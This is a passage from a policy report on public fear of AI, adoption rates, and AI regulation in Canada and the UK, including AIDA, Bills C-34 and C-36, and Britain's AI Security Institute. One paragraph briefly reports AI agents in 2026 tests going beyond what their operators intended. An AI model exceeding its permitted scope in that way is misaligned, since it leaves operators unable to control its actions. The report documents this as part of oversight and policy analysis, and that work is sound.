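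American firms that did not use AI said this was mainly because it did not apply to their business, the same reason Canadian firms gave later. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports this from the US Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey. It also found that use rose from 3.7 to 5.4 per cent of firms between September 2023 and February 2024, though these rates are now far out of date.

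Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, gets a different answer because it asks only firms that have considered AI and decided against it, which excludes most of those that think AI irrelevant. The remaining firms most often mention a lack of expertise, and many also mention unclear legal liability and worries about breaching data-protection rules. These last two reasons are the closest that business surveys come to recording fear, and rules could affect them in opposite ways. A clear law on who pays when an AI system causes damage might reassure a cautious manager, while a stricter privacy law might give the same manager another reason to wait.

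Firms that call AI "not relevant" may later change their minds. In Denmark's official survey, the share of firms not using AI fell from 85 per cent in 2023 to 41 per cent in 2026. If the firms were roughly the same ones, about half of the non-users started using AI within three years. Some of them had presumably thought it irrelevant until a competitor or a software supplier showed them a use for it. A manager who distrusts AI may also prefer to call it irrelevant, so the Canadian figure probably understates fear a little.

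### Worried people use AI anyway

Comparisons between countries can hide differences within them, since nervous Canadians might use AI less than relaxed Canadians even if Canada as a whole uses it a lot. Ipsos has asked about this fairly directly. On average, 63 per cent of people agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, compared with 49 per cent in the United States. People who disagreed might trust AI and use it, or distrust it and avoid it. Given how nervous Americans are, many of the Americans who disagreed were probably avoiding it.

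Americans are nevertheless taking up AI quickly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who were nervous about AI stayed at around 64 per cent. The 72 per cent is more than twice Microsoft's American figure because it counts anyone who has ever tried a tool, including those who gave up.

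The same survey found Americans much less comfortable with AI when it makes decisions about them than when they use it themselves. Chatbot use fits this pattern. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 38 per cent of those with jobs used chatbots for work tasks. At most a quarter of all adults used them for medical advice, 13 per cent for news, and 10 per cent for emotional support. Fear may keep some of these numbers down, but many people did not need medical advice or already had a news source they liked.

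Worry also changes how people use AI without stopping them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results trusted them. Many of those who had seen them said they checked the answers against other sources, especially on health or politics. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash and then calls a doctor out of worry still counts as a user in adoption statistics, although the call removes much of the risk and some of the time saved.

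Experiments give better evidence of cause. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, and linked the answers to official employment records. Women were 20 points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT. The main barriers were employers' restrictions and workers' feeling that they needed training. The researchers then told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their job. This changed their beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they used it. The experiment varied expected benefit rather than fear, so it doesn't rule out an effect of fear. But it shows that people's intentions can change with little change in their behaviour, which is a problem for every survey that asks people whether they would use AI if they trusted it more.

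In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. These models predicted things like students' grades, however, and people may treat a chatbot quite differently.

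Better knowledge of AI might not help as much as the Canadian strategy assumes. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) compared countries, ran several experiments and found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, even though they did not think better of its abilities or ethics. The researchers attribute this to AI seeming magical to people who don't know how it works. Training may still help firms, because their problem is that no one on staff knows how to use AI, but it could backfire as a way to win over the public.

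### Would rules make people use it more?

The largest study supporting the claim that safeguards build trust is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, and 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate. Roughly four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as human oversight, accuracy checks or independent auditing.

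The same study is also good evidence that people use AI without trusting it. It found that 66 per cent of respondents used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. At least one respondent in five therefore used it regularly without being willing to trust it, even if everyone who trusted it was also a regular user. Safeguards might reassure or protect these people, but can't turn them into users because they already use AI.

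About three in five survey respondents in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with about two in five in advanced economies, and those in emerging economies also reported using it more. This is weak evidence that trust increases use, because Microsoft's records show far less use in poorer countries. The surveys probably differ from the records because they over-represent educated city-dwellers in poorer countries.

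In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people about AI in everyday and high-stakes situations, with and without a label showing that an auditor had approved the system. The label raised both trust and willingness to use the system, and people wanted a label more where the stakes were high. But the respondents only rated descriptions and did not have to decide whether to use a system. Given the Danish result, a rise in stated willingness is weak evidence that people will use AI more.

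AI rules and AI use have no obvious relationship across countries. The EU's AI Act applies equally in Ireland, France, Germany, Poland and Italy, but in early 2026 individual use was 48 per cent in Ireland and France, 31 per cent in Germany and Poland, and 30 per cent in Italy. It was also 31 per cent in the United States, which has almost no federal rules for AI. Some of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, and most users have probably never heard of it, so these figures test the effect of having a law more than the effect of being well protected. The comparison is still relevant to the Canadian argument, because ministers there expect privacy and online-safety laws to build trust before anybody has seen them enforced.

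Across the nine countries in the table, the link between AI use and the share of people who trust their government to regulate AI responsibly depends almost entirely on Singapore, which has by far the most trust and the most use. The correlation is nearly 0.8 with Singapore and 0.2 without it, which is about what chance would produce. Singapore's government has also spent heavily on digital services for decades, which could explain both its citizens' trust and their use of AI.

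In March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after adding privacy notices and age checks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways round the block rose sharply, as did use of Tor, a tool that hides a user's location. The regulator's serious public warning about privacy did not persuade these users to stop, though programmers are unusually able to get round a ban and unusually keen on AI.

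That case tests whether a ban lowers use, but no study has yet tested in the same way whether a safeguard raises it. Such a study would need a safeguard that began in some places or sectors before others, such as mandatory audits of medical AI, and records of what patients and doctors did before and after. For now, the claim that rules speed up adoption rests on what people tell researchers they would do.

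### How long a delay?

Assuming that fear explains the whole gap in AI use between Canada and France gives a rough upper limit on how long it delays individuals. France has the highest use of the Western countries in the table. Canadian use rose by 2.3 points between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, or about half a point a month. At that pace Canada would take about 20 months to reach the French level. Britain, where use is higher and growing faster, would take about eight. Both figures are almost certainly too high, because other differences between these countries also affect use. Germany, for example, is much less nervous than Canada but has lower use. For ordinary chatbot use by adults in rich countries, a delay of a few months is plausible, though there may be none.

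The Canadian survey also puts a ceiling on how much fear could be slowing adoption by firms. If 78 per cent of the 88 per cent of Canadian businesses without AI really have no use for it, about 19 in every hundred firms might want AI but be holding back. If fear were the only thing stopping them, removing it would raise Canadian use from 12 to about 31 per cent, still well below Denmark's 42 per cent in the same year. Most of them probably have other reasons, such as cost or a lack of skilled staff. The calculation also assumes that the remaining firms will continue to have no use for AI, which the Danish figures make doubtful. Even so, a government that wanted more firms to use AI would do better to show them what it could do for their business than to calm their fears.

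Fear could cause longer delays where AI makes decisions about people, as in medical diagnosis, hiring, welfare benefits and policing. Americans are least comfortable with AI in these areas, and people check AI answers most carefully when health is at stake. Hospitals and benefits offices have to answer to patients, staff and voters, so a small group of worried people can hold up a system that everyone else would accept. Nearly all the evidence for this is about attitudes, and there are no international statistics on how many hospitals have postponed an AI system because patients objected. A delay of years is plausible in these areas, and it may be worthwhile because mistakes there do the most harm.

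## Canada: a failed AI law, then a strategy to raise adoption

Canada's federal government proposed a general law on AI in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. In December 2026 the country still had no such law, although most Canadians in the Angus Reid poll wanted strict regulation. The bill died in Parliament, and a new minister chose not to revive it. After a mass shooting, the government introduced a narrower bill on social media and chatbots.

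### What the 2022 bill would have done

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which mainly rewrote the privacy law for businesses. According to *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a company that designed an AI system or offered it for use would have had to decide whether the system was "high-impact". If it was, the company would have had to find and reduce the risks of harm and discrimination, check that its measures worked, keep records, publish a plain description of the system, and notify the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to.

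The minister could have demanded a company's records, ordered an audit at its expense and told it to fix whatever the auditor found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using it. Breaking these duties would have carried a fine of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever was greater. Knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that then did serious harm would have raised the maximum to C$25 million or 5 per cent, and individuals could have faced almost five years in prison.

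The bill did not define the terms on which these duties depended. Cabinet would later have decided by regulation, without a vote in Parliament, what made a system high-impact and what counted as material harm. It would also have designed the system of administrative penalties, which are fines a regulator can impose without a trial. A firm selling scheduling software to hospitals could not have told from the bill whether the law would cover it. Thompson (2023), in *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*, wrote for the law firm Dentons that AIDA "lacks substance".

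The enforcement arrangements were also weak. The minister could, but did not have to, appoint a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner, and could delegate to that person any power except making regulations. The law firm Blakes contrasted this official with Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who is an independent agent of Parliament. The minister who would have policed AI companies was also responsible for helping Canadian industry grow.

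AIDA exempted federal departments, the defence ministry and the intelligence agencies. It could have covered a bank's lending software but not a federal department's software for sorting immigration applications. An article on the legal site Mondaq called this dangerous, because people who dislike how a bank uses AI can change banks but cannot choose another government.

### Two and a half years in Parliament

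According to the Mondaq article, AIDA's appearance in a privacy bill surprised many people, and the government had not significantly consulted industry or civil society beforehand. In March 2023, the government tried to reassure them with a companion document explaining how the law would work. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) wrote in *AIDA companion document* that the government's document was meant to calm unease among MPs and the public that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill". He thought it left the fundamental criticisms unanswered.

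Officials planned to do most of the consulting later, before writing the regulations and again once they had a draft, according to The Logic's *Ottawa shares thinking on new AI rules*. They expected the rules to take effect no earlier than 2025, or two years after the law passed. MPs would therefore have voted on the outline of the law before officials had consulted the public on its substance.

ChatGPT created a further problem, because the original bill had no category for a system with many uses. On 28 November 2023 (the date given in a guide on Mondaq), Champagne sent the House of Commons industry committee a set of amendments. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) compares them with the original text. The amendments would make a system high-impact if one of its intended uses fell into a class listed in a schedule to the law itself. They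 also defined general-purpose systems.

The schedule partly answered the complaint that the bill was an empty shell, because Parliament would now vote on the list. But the amendments came 17 months after the bill and gave the committee a substantially different text to study.

Business groups wanted further changes. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to narrow the law's definition of AI and bring it closer to the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The Chamber also wanted the law to focus on risks to individuals rather than on the data a system processed.

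On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ends a session and kills unfinished government bills. C-27 died that day, and the industry committee stopped studying it (Gowling WLG, *Bill C-36 timeline of developments*, 2026).

### Why AIDA failed

The immediate cause of the bill's failure was that time ran out, but the government had had more than two and a half years to pass it. Trudeau's Liberals also lacked a majority in the House, so they needed another party's support to move a bill through committee. That made delay more likely, but it did not force ministers to introduce a bill that needed so much rewriting.

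Poor design probably mattered most, because it caused much of the delay. The bill said little about whom it covered, so ministers had to explain it and then supply the missing parts while MPs were studying it. If the bill had included a clearer list of high-impact uses in 2022, the committee could have spent its time on whether the list was right.

Bundling AIDA with privacy reform made this worse. The AI provisions came last in C-27, after a privacy act of 130 sections and a separate act to create a tribunal. They depended on a privacy reform that had already failed once, when Bill C-11 died at the 2021 election. A separate AI bill might still have been slow. The third version of the privacy reform, which had no AI act attached, had only reached first reading by September 2026.

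More consultation might have won the bill allies. Some critics wanted a stronger law, with an independent commissioner and no exemption for government, while others wanted a lighter one that exempted research. The Mondaq article included all of these demands. Few people outside government had much reason to defend the bill as it stood.

The evidence that industry opposition caused AIDA to fail is weaker. The Chamber of Commerce asked for different definitions, and companies that expected to sell in Europe had some reason to want a Canadian law compatible with the European one. Industry's preferences may have mattered more later, when a new government was deciding which lapsed bills to reintroduce.

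Nervousness about AI rose sharply in many countries while Parliament was considering AIDA or about to consider it. This greater fear did not make up for the definitions missing from the bill or give the government a majority.

The loss of AIDA was also smaller than it may appear. Even if Parliament had passed the bill in the week it was prorogued, the government's two-year timetable would have brought the rules into force in about January 2027. Canada would probably still have had no working AI law in December 2026, although companies would have known what rules were coming.

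### The turn to adoption

AIDA died because of prorogation, but that does not explain why nobody brought it back. The Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, who appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. Geist reported that Solomon began by saying the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. That government was also Liberal, so AIDA lost its support without a change of ruling party.

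Solomon's alternative was the AI for All strategy of 4 June 2026, which described low AI literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on the use of AI. According to the Government of Canada, only 24 per cent of Canadians have had any AI training, and fewer than four in ten say they have moderate or high knowledge of AI. Under the strategy, the government planned free courses for the public and AI agents for every post-secondary student.

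The target for firms is ambitious by recent Canadian standards. Raising the share of businesses using AI from 12 per cent in mid-2025 to 60 per cent in 2034 would require an increase of more than five points a year, over twice the 2.5 points that firms' own plans implied for the year to mid-2026. Denmark's rate rose much faster, by 44 points in three years, though the Danish figures leave out the smallest firms.

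Ministers do not seem to have settled whether low trust slows the adoption of AI or slow adoption lowers trust. According to the strategy, low trust holds back use, but according to the Prime Minister's launch statement, Canada's slow adoption "risks undermining public trust". If the strategy is right, the government should want the strongest rules that people would believe in, but if the launch statement is right, rules to build trust are less urgent than help for firms.

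Most of the strategy's safety measures were voluntary, like the Trusted AI certificate, or advisory. The government had launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, shortly before AIDA died. It now promised C$50 million to expand the institute, the same amount as for a programme to help artists use AI and a quarter of the C$200 million for AI projects in health. The government said it would work with frontier AI companies on security threats, but it did not propose any power to make them cooperate.

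The polls can support a different policy. The government treated distrust of AI as a lack of confidence and knowledge that training could fix. The Angus Reid result suggests that many Canadians distrust AI partly because they think nobody is controlling it, and training in how to use AI would not change that. Neither poll can show which explanation is right, because nobody asked the same people both why they distrusted AI and what would change their minds. The more than 11,000 submissions to a national consultation might have helped, but Geist complained that what the government reported differed from what it had heard.

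Geist thought Canada was justified in dropping a European-style AI act, given the EU's difficulties in carrying out its own. His main criticism was that the strategy put off the hard choices, above all on transparency. He wanted a law requiring companies to disclose where they use AI and which works they trained it on, and requiring disclosure of government demands for users' information. He considered privacy and online-safety laws necessary but thought they would not deal with automated hiring or police use of AI.

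He also doubted the government's sincerity on privacy. On the day the strategy came out, a committee was reviewing the government's Bill C-22, which would require companies to keep metadata, the records of who communicated with whom and when. This would not reassure people who distrust AI because they fear surveillance.

### Tumbler Ridge and the chatbot bill

In the Tumbler Ridge shooting of 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people, most of them at the town's secondary school. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content. The company had considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting.

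A company had therefore written and applied its own rule, and nobody outside it had any say in the threshold. Canada was left with this arrangement when AIDA died. AIDA might well not have changed the outcome, because its rules would not yet have been in force and it dealt with high-impact systems rather than individual users.

Six days after releasing the strategy, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. One reason it gave, on the web page *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, was that "voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace" with online harms. The government had thus decided that voluntary measures were inadequate for chatbots, while it was offering voluntary certification for AI products in general.

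Large chatbot services would have a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of their chatbots communicating seven kinds of harmful content, such as material that incites violence or leads a child to self-harm. They would also have to reduce the risk of their chatbots posing as a human or a doctor, encouraging suicide or violence, or manipulating users into an attachment that cuts them off from other people.

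If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or to kill or seriously injure somebody, the service would also have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a human was available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this duty as almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

The duty only partly fits the case. Interrupting the conversation might have helped the attacker, or might have sent them to another chatbot. Companies would also have to publish safety plans, but DLA Piper notes that this requirement covers policies and statistics, not reports of particular incidents. A company in OpenAI's position would apparently still decide for itself whether to call the police. There is a serious argument for leaving that decision to companies. Before the bill appeared, Geist warned that mandatory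 reporting could turn AI companies into surveillance arms of the state. People who confide in a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might also stop if they expected a police visit.

The government had proposed an Online Harms Act, Bill C-63, in 2024, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but that bill also failed to pass. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes the new bill as broader than C-63, which concentrated on social media. The shooting most likely added strict chatbot duties to a plan officials already had and made that plan harder for MPs to oppose. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited the shooting before the committee, though as an example of what online hate can lead to.

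### What C-34 leaves undecided

Bill C-34 would set up a Digital Safety Commission with three to five full-time members, appointed by cabinet for up to five years. It could summon witnesses, demand documents, inspect companies and issue orders with the force of a court order. It could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, and courts could impose fines of up to C$20 million or 5 per cent for the worst offences. The commission would be more independent than AIDA's commissioner, who would have been an official working under a minister. Schuler reported in November, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, that OpenMedia, a group that campaigns for internet users' rights, had still asked the committee to strengthen the commission's independence.

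Like AIDA, the new bill leaves the details for later. It does not set the number of users that would bring a chatbot under the law or the standards for keeping children safe. *Regulator First, Rules Later* (Geist, 2026) counts roughly 50 key decisions left to cabinet or to a commission that does not exist. One Liberal MP replied during the debate that settling everything in the bill would take 1,500 pages.

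The comparison with AIDA has limits because C-34 lists the harmful content and behaviour that companies must deal with, so a chatbot company can read it and know roughly what the government expects. It is less clear when the rules would apply. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Conservative MP, citing government estimates, told the House the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work.

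That delay matters most for the bill's most publicized part, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. A service could win an exemption by satisfying the commission that it protects children, but the ban may begin before the commission can grant any. Adults might then have to prove their age too. MediaPolicy.ca expects most of them to be verified automatically from their search and posting history, and people close to 16 to need photo ID or a face scan. In this case, fear for children would both produce a safeguard and reduce social media use. The bill does not set the same minimum age for chatbots, although regulations could add age limits.

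The second-reading debate began on 21 October, and the House approved the bill in principle on 29 October. The heritage committee then heard witnesses from mid-November. By 5 December it had one day of testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. The opposition parties have not rejected the idea of a regulator. Collins (2026), in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*, reported that the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois wanted more transparency about the regulator, and the Conservatives also want a narrower definition of hate speech. This time the Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass if the government still supports it.

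C-34 covers a small part of what worries Canadians about AI. It does not address job losses, and it would not require anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before release. The AI Safety Institute studies such risks but can only advise.

### The privacy bill

Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on 15 June 2026. It is the third attempt in six years to replace the federal privacy law for businesses (Fasken, *Bill C-36*, 2026). The existing law is more than 25 years old, and the Government of Canada (2026) noted that it predates deepfakes and the large-scale use of AI.

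The bill addresses some AI harms that people cannot avoid by staying away from chatbots. It includes rights concerning automated decisions and restrictions on surveillance pricing, though The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* reported that details of the pricing rules were still missing.

Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, put the maximum fine at C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, while The Next Web put it at C$25 million or 5 per cent. Both are probably correct, because the privacy part of C-27 used the lower figures for administrative penalties and the higher ones for criminal fines.

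The new law would move enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner to a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. A single commission could handle both online safety and privacy at a chatbot company, but it would have to apply two large new laws while hiring its first staff. In *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), Parliament Audit does not expect the law to take effect until about 2030. The bill was still at first reading when Rijo wrote on 19 September, just before MPs returned from their summer break.

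### Canada on the five questions

The table applies the five questions to the failed law, the institute and the two bills. It omits the voluntary Trusted AI certificate.

| Question | AIDA | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Bill C-34 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in statute? | No, it died in January 2025 | No | No, in committee in December 2026 | No, at first reading in September 2026 |
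| Does an independent body have powers? | Strong powers, but a minister would have held them | No powers over companies | Yes, if passed | Yes, if passed |
| Does that body have money and staff? | Never set up | C$50 million promised for expansion | Not set up; companies could be charged for its costs | Not set up |
| Has it survived a change of government or attempted repeal? | No, the next government dropped it | Yes, a change of prime minister | Not tested | Not tested |
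| Has anyone used it? | No | For research and evaluations that bind nobody | No | No |

The institute has survived, possibly because it is not a threat to anyone. Carney's government could expand it without passing a bill or asking companies for anything, and a later government could close it just as easily. So far, Canada has been more willing to fund advice about AI than to give anyone authority over it.

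Bill C-34 has the best chance of becoming a durable safety institution, but passing it would not be enough. Its provisions take effect only when cabinet orders them to, so a government that lost interest could leave parts of the law unused without repealing it. The age limit also risks a court challenge on freedom of expression grounds, and a French court has already blocked a similar ban. The government estimates that the commission would take 12 to 18 months to start working, which means 2028 if Parliament passed the bill in the spring of 2027. The next federal election is due by October 2029, so the commission would have about a year to hire staff, write the rules and use its powers on a chatbot company before voters could change the government.

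## The United Kingdom: a testing institute without legal powers

Canada's government wrote an AI bill that did not pass in Parliament. The British government promised one in 2024 but had not introduced it by December 2026. Britain has a public testing body that the leading American AI companies allow to examine their models before release, although no law requires them to. Although 62 per cent of people in Britain say AI products make them nervous, ministers of both main parties have defended this arrangement.

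### Principles first, then an institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its approach to AI in March 2023 in a white paper, a formal policy statement. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI in their fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. For example, the medicines regulator would apply them to diagnostic software and the financial regulator to lending. The principles were not legally binding, so nobody could fine a company for breaching them. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI Governance*, the government wanted a framework that avoided "unnecessary blanket rules".

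In November 2023 Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute around the same time. Kanishka Narayan, speaking to Parliament as AI minister in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), called the institute the first body of its kind in the world. Companies agreed at the summit to let governments test their models before release, but not all of them did so. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models, and that a committee of MPs wanted the next government to identify any company that had refused.

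In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. He told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and AI-assisted crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. Donald Trump had returned to the White House a few weeks earlier, and Britain and the United States had just declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The narrower remit took the institute further from many everyday worries, such as whether hiring software rejects people unfairly. It still studies the risk of people losing control of AI.

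### Testing by invitation

The companies decide what the institute sees. They give its staff early access to a model, and the staff test whether it could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold. The institute shares its findings with the company and national security bodies. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that the institute had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

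The institute has more than a hundred technical experts. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government gave no separate figure for the institute.

In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could handle reliably had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Narayan cited the finding to MPs as a reason for the government to act, so the institute's research does reach ministers.

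In July 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard questioned Narayan about the limits of voluntary access, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Maynard said that the institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its testing time was so short. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee fuller evidence. He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a law that secured access to models before release, and that Britain was the only one to get it from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not rule out a law but saw no reason to abandon a method he thought was working.

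Britain's unusual access is good evidence that companies will cooperate with a government that has real expertise, but weaker evidence of what they would do if a model tested badly shortly before its launch. Narayan conceded that Britain "cannot stop those models" from being released. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, added that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models, so the institute may need the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

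The institute has had a safety failure of its own. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their operators intended in tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results. No British law required the institute or the companies to tell anyone.

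### The promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won a large majority, so it did not face the shortage of votes that slowed Canada's bill. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, ministers said they would seek to establish such a law. But their list of bills for the session did not include one.

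The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. A law on a handful of companies could have been short, but adding copyright meant first settling a dispute between AI companies and the musicians, writers and publishers whose work they use for training. A year later, peers were still complaining that ministers had not settled it.

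The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, but it included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let regulators set up sandboxes in any part of the economy. In a sandbox, a regulator relaxes certain rules for a limited trial so a firm can test a product under supervision. The business minister Blair McDougall told the Business and Trade Committee that sandboxes could speed up the use of AI in clinical trials and help with autonomous ships, for which Britain has no regulatory framework.

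Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, objected in the Lords debate that a successful trial could lead ministers to disapply a law permanently. That may be the right result if the trial shows the rule is useless. But a sandbox does not help people who want protection from AI that no rule yet covers. Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single AI regulator, asked Lloyd why the government had dropped its original commitment to legislate. She argued in reply for relying on existing regulators.

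### The case for existing regulators

Lloyd argued that AI has so many uses that the state should regulate most of it where people use it, through regulators who already know the risks in their sectors. In January 2026 ministers wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. Data-protection law and the Online Safety Act already apply to some AI, and Lloyd thought a separate AI regulator for legal services would duplicate existing work. Other peers added that one body could not cover defence, health and education, and that compliance costs would favour large companies over small ones.

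A body that understands medicine will judge diagnostic software better than a general AI office could, which is a strong argument against one regulator for every use of AI. The argument is weaker where no regulator is responsible. Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative who called the debate, gave the example of young people who don't know that software has rejected them for jobs, and asked what happens in fields with no competent regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also criticised the fragmented system and the lack of effective remedies. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the committee wanted a new oversight body with strong powers, covering the whole AI supply chain.

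The case also does not address Labour's 2024 pledge of rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, argued that the serious risks of such models begin while companies are developing them. The medicines regulator can assess a product that a hospital wants to buy, but it has no reason to examine a general-purpose model that can find flaws in banking software. The institute does examine such models, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

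### What Britons tell pollsters

British polls show broad support for stronger rules than the country has. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of the British public. In it, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey, and 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

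In the Lords debate, Clement-Jones quoted two more Ada Lovelace Institute findings: 89 per cent of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 48 per cent rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries. He did not give the wording of either question, so the figures are hard to compare. Still, the gap suggests that people are less firm about regulation when the question includes a drawback, and ministers talk most about the drawback of falling behind other countries.

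The best-known British figure on prior approval comes from a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 adults, commissioned by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful models. In the poll, 87 per cent said they would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter" than humans. The 60 per cent is more informative, because a ban clearly means giving something up, while the question about proof of safety mentioned no drawback.

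There is less British evidence on audits. KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that independent auditing would raise trust, but that finding combines data from 47 countries. None of these results shows that Britons would change their vote over AI.

### Why deepfakes were different

Alongside its promise on powerful models, Labour's manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and the government kept that second promise. In 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. Ministers brought the offence into force in early 2026, after people had used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, boasted of the deepfake ban, of standing up to "the richest man in the world", and of a planned ban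 on social media for under-16s.

Online safety is the other area where binding rules advanced. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search companies to reduce illegal content and protect children. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Conservatives first set out their plans in 2019, and Ofcom did not begin enforcing the main duties until 2025. Harper told the Lords that an AI law should avoid such a delay.

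Part of the explanation is that victims of deepfakes and online abuse could describe what had happened to them, while the danger of a frontier model helping somebody build a weapon is still mainly a forecast. The government could also rely on existing bodies to enforce the new rules, since the police could handle a new offence and Ofcom already regulated media companies.

Ministers also had less to lose by acting against apps that undress women than by regulating frontier models, which they want for economic growth and national security, and they want the companies to keep giving the institute access. Deference to Washington explains less than it appears to, since Britain has kept the Online Safety Act even though American officials have attacked it as censorship. Lord Black of Brentwood offered another reason to doubt that firm rules drive companies away, pointing out that Google had just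 promised publishers worldwide more control over how it uses their work after Britain's competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business.

### Warnings without a bill

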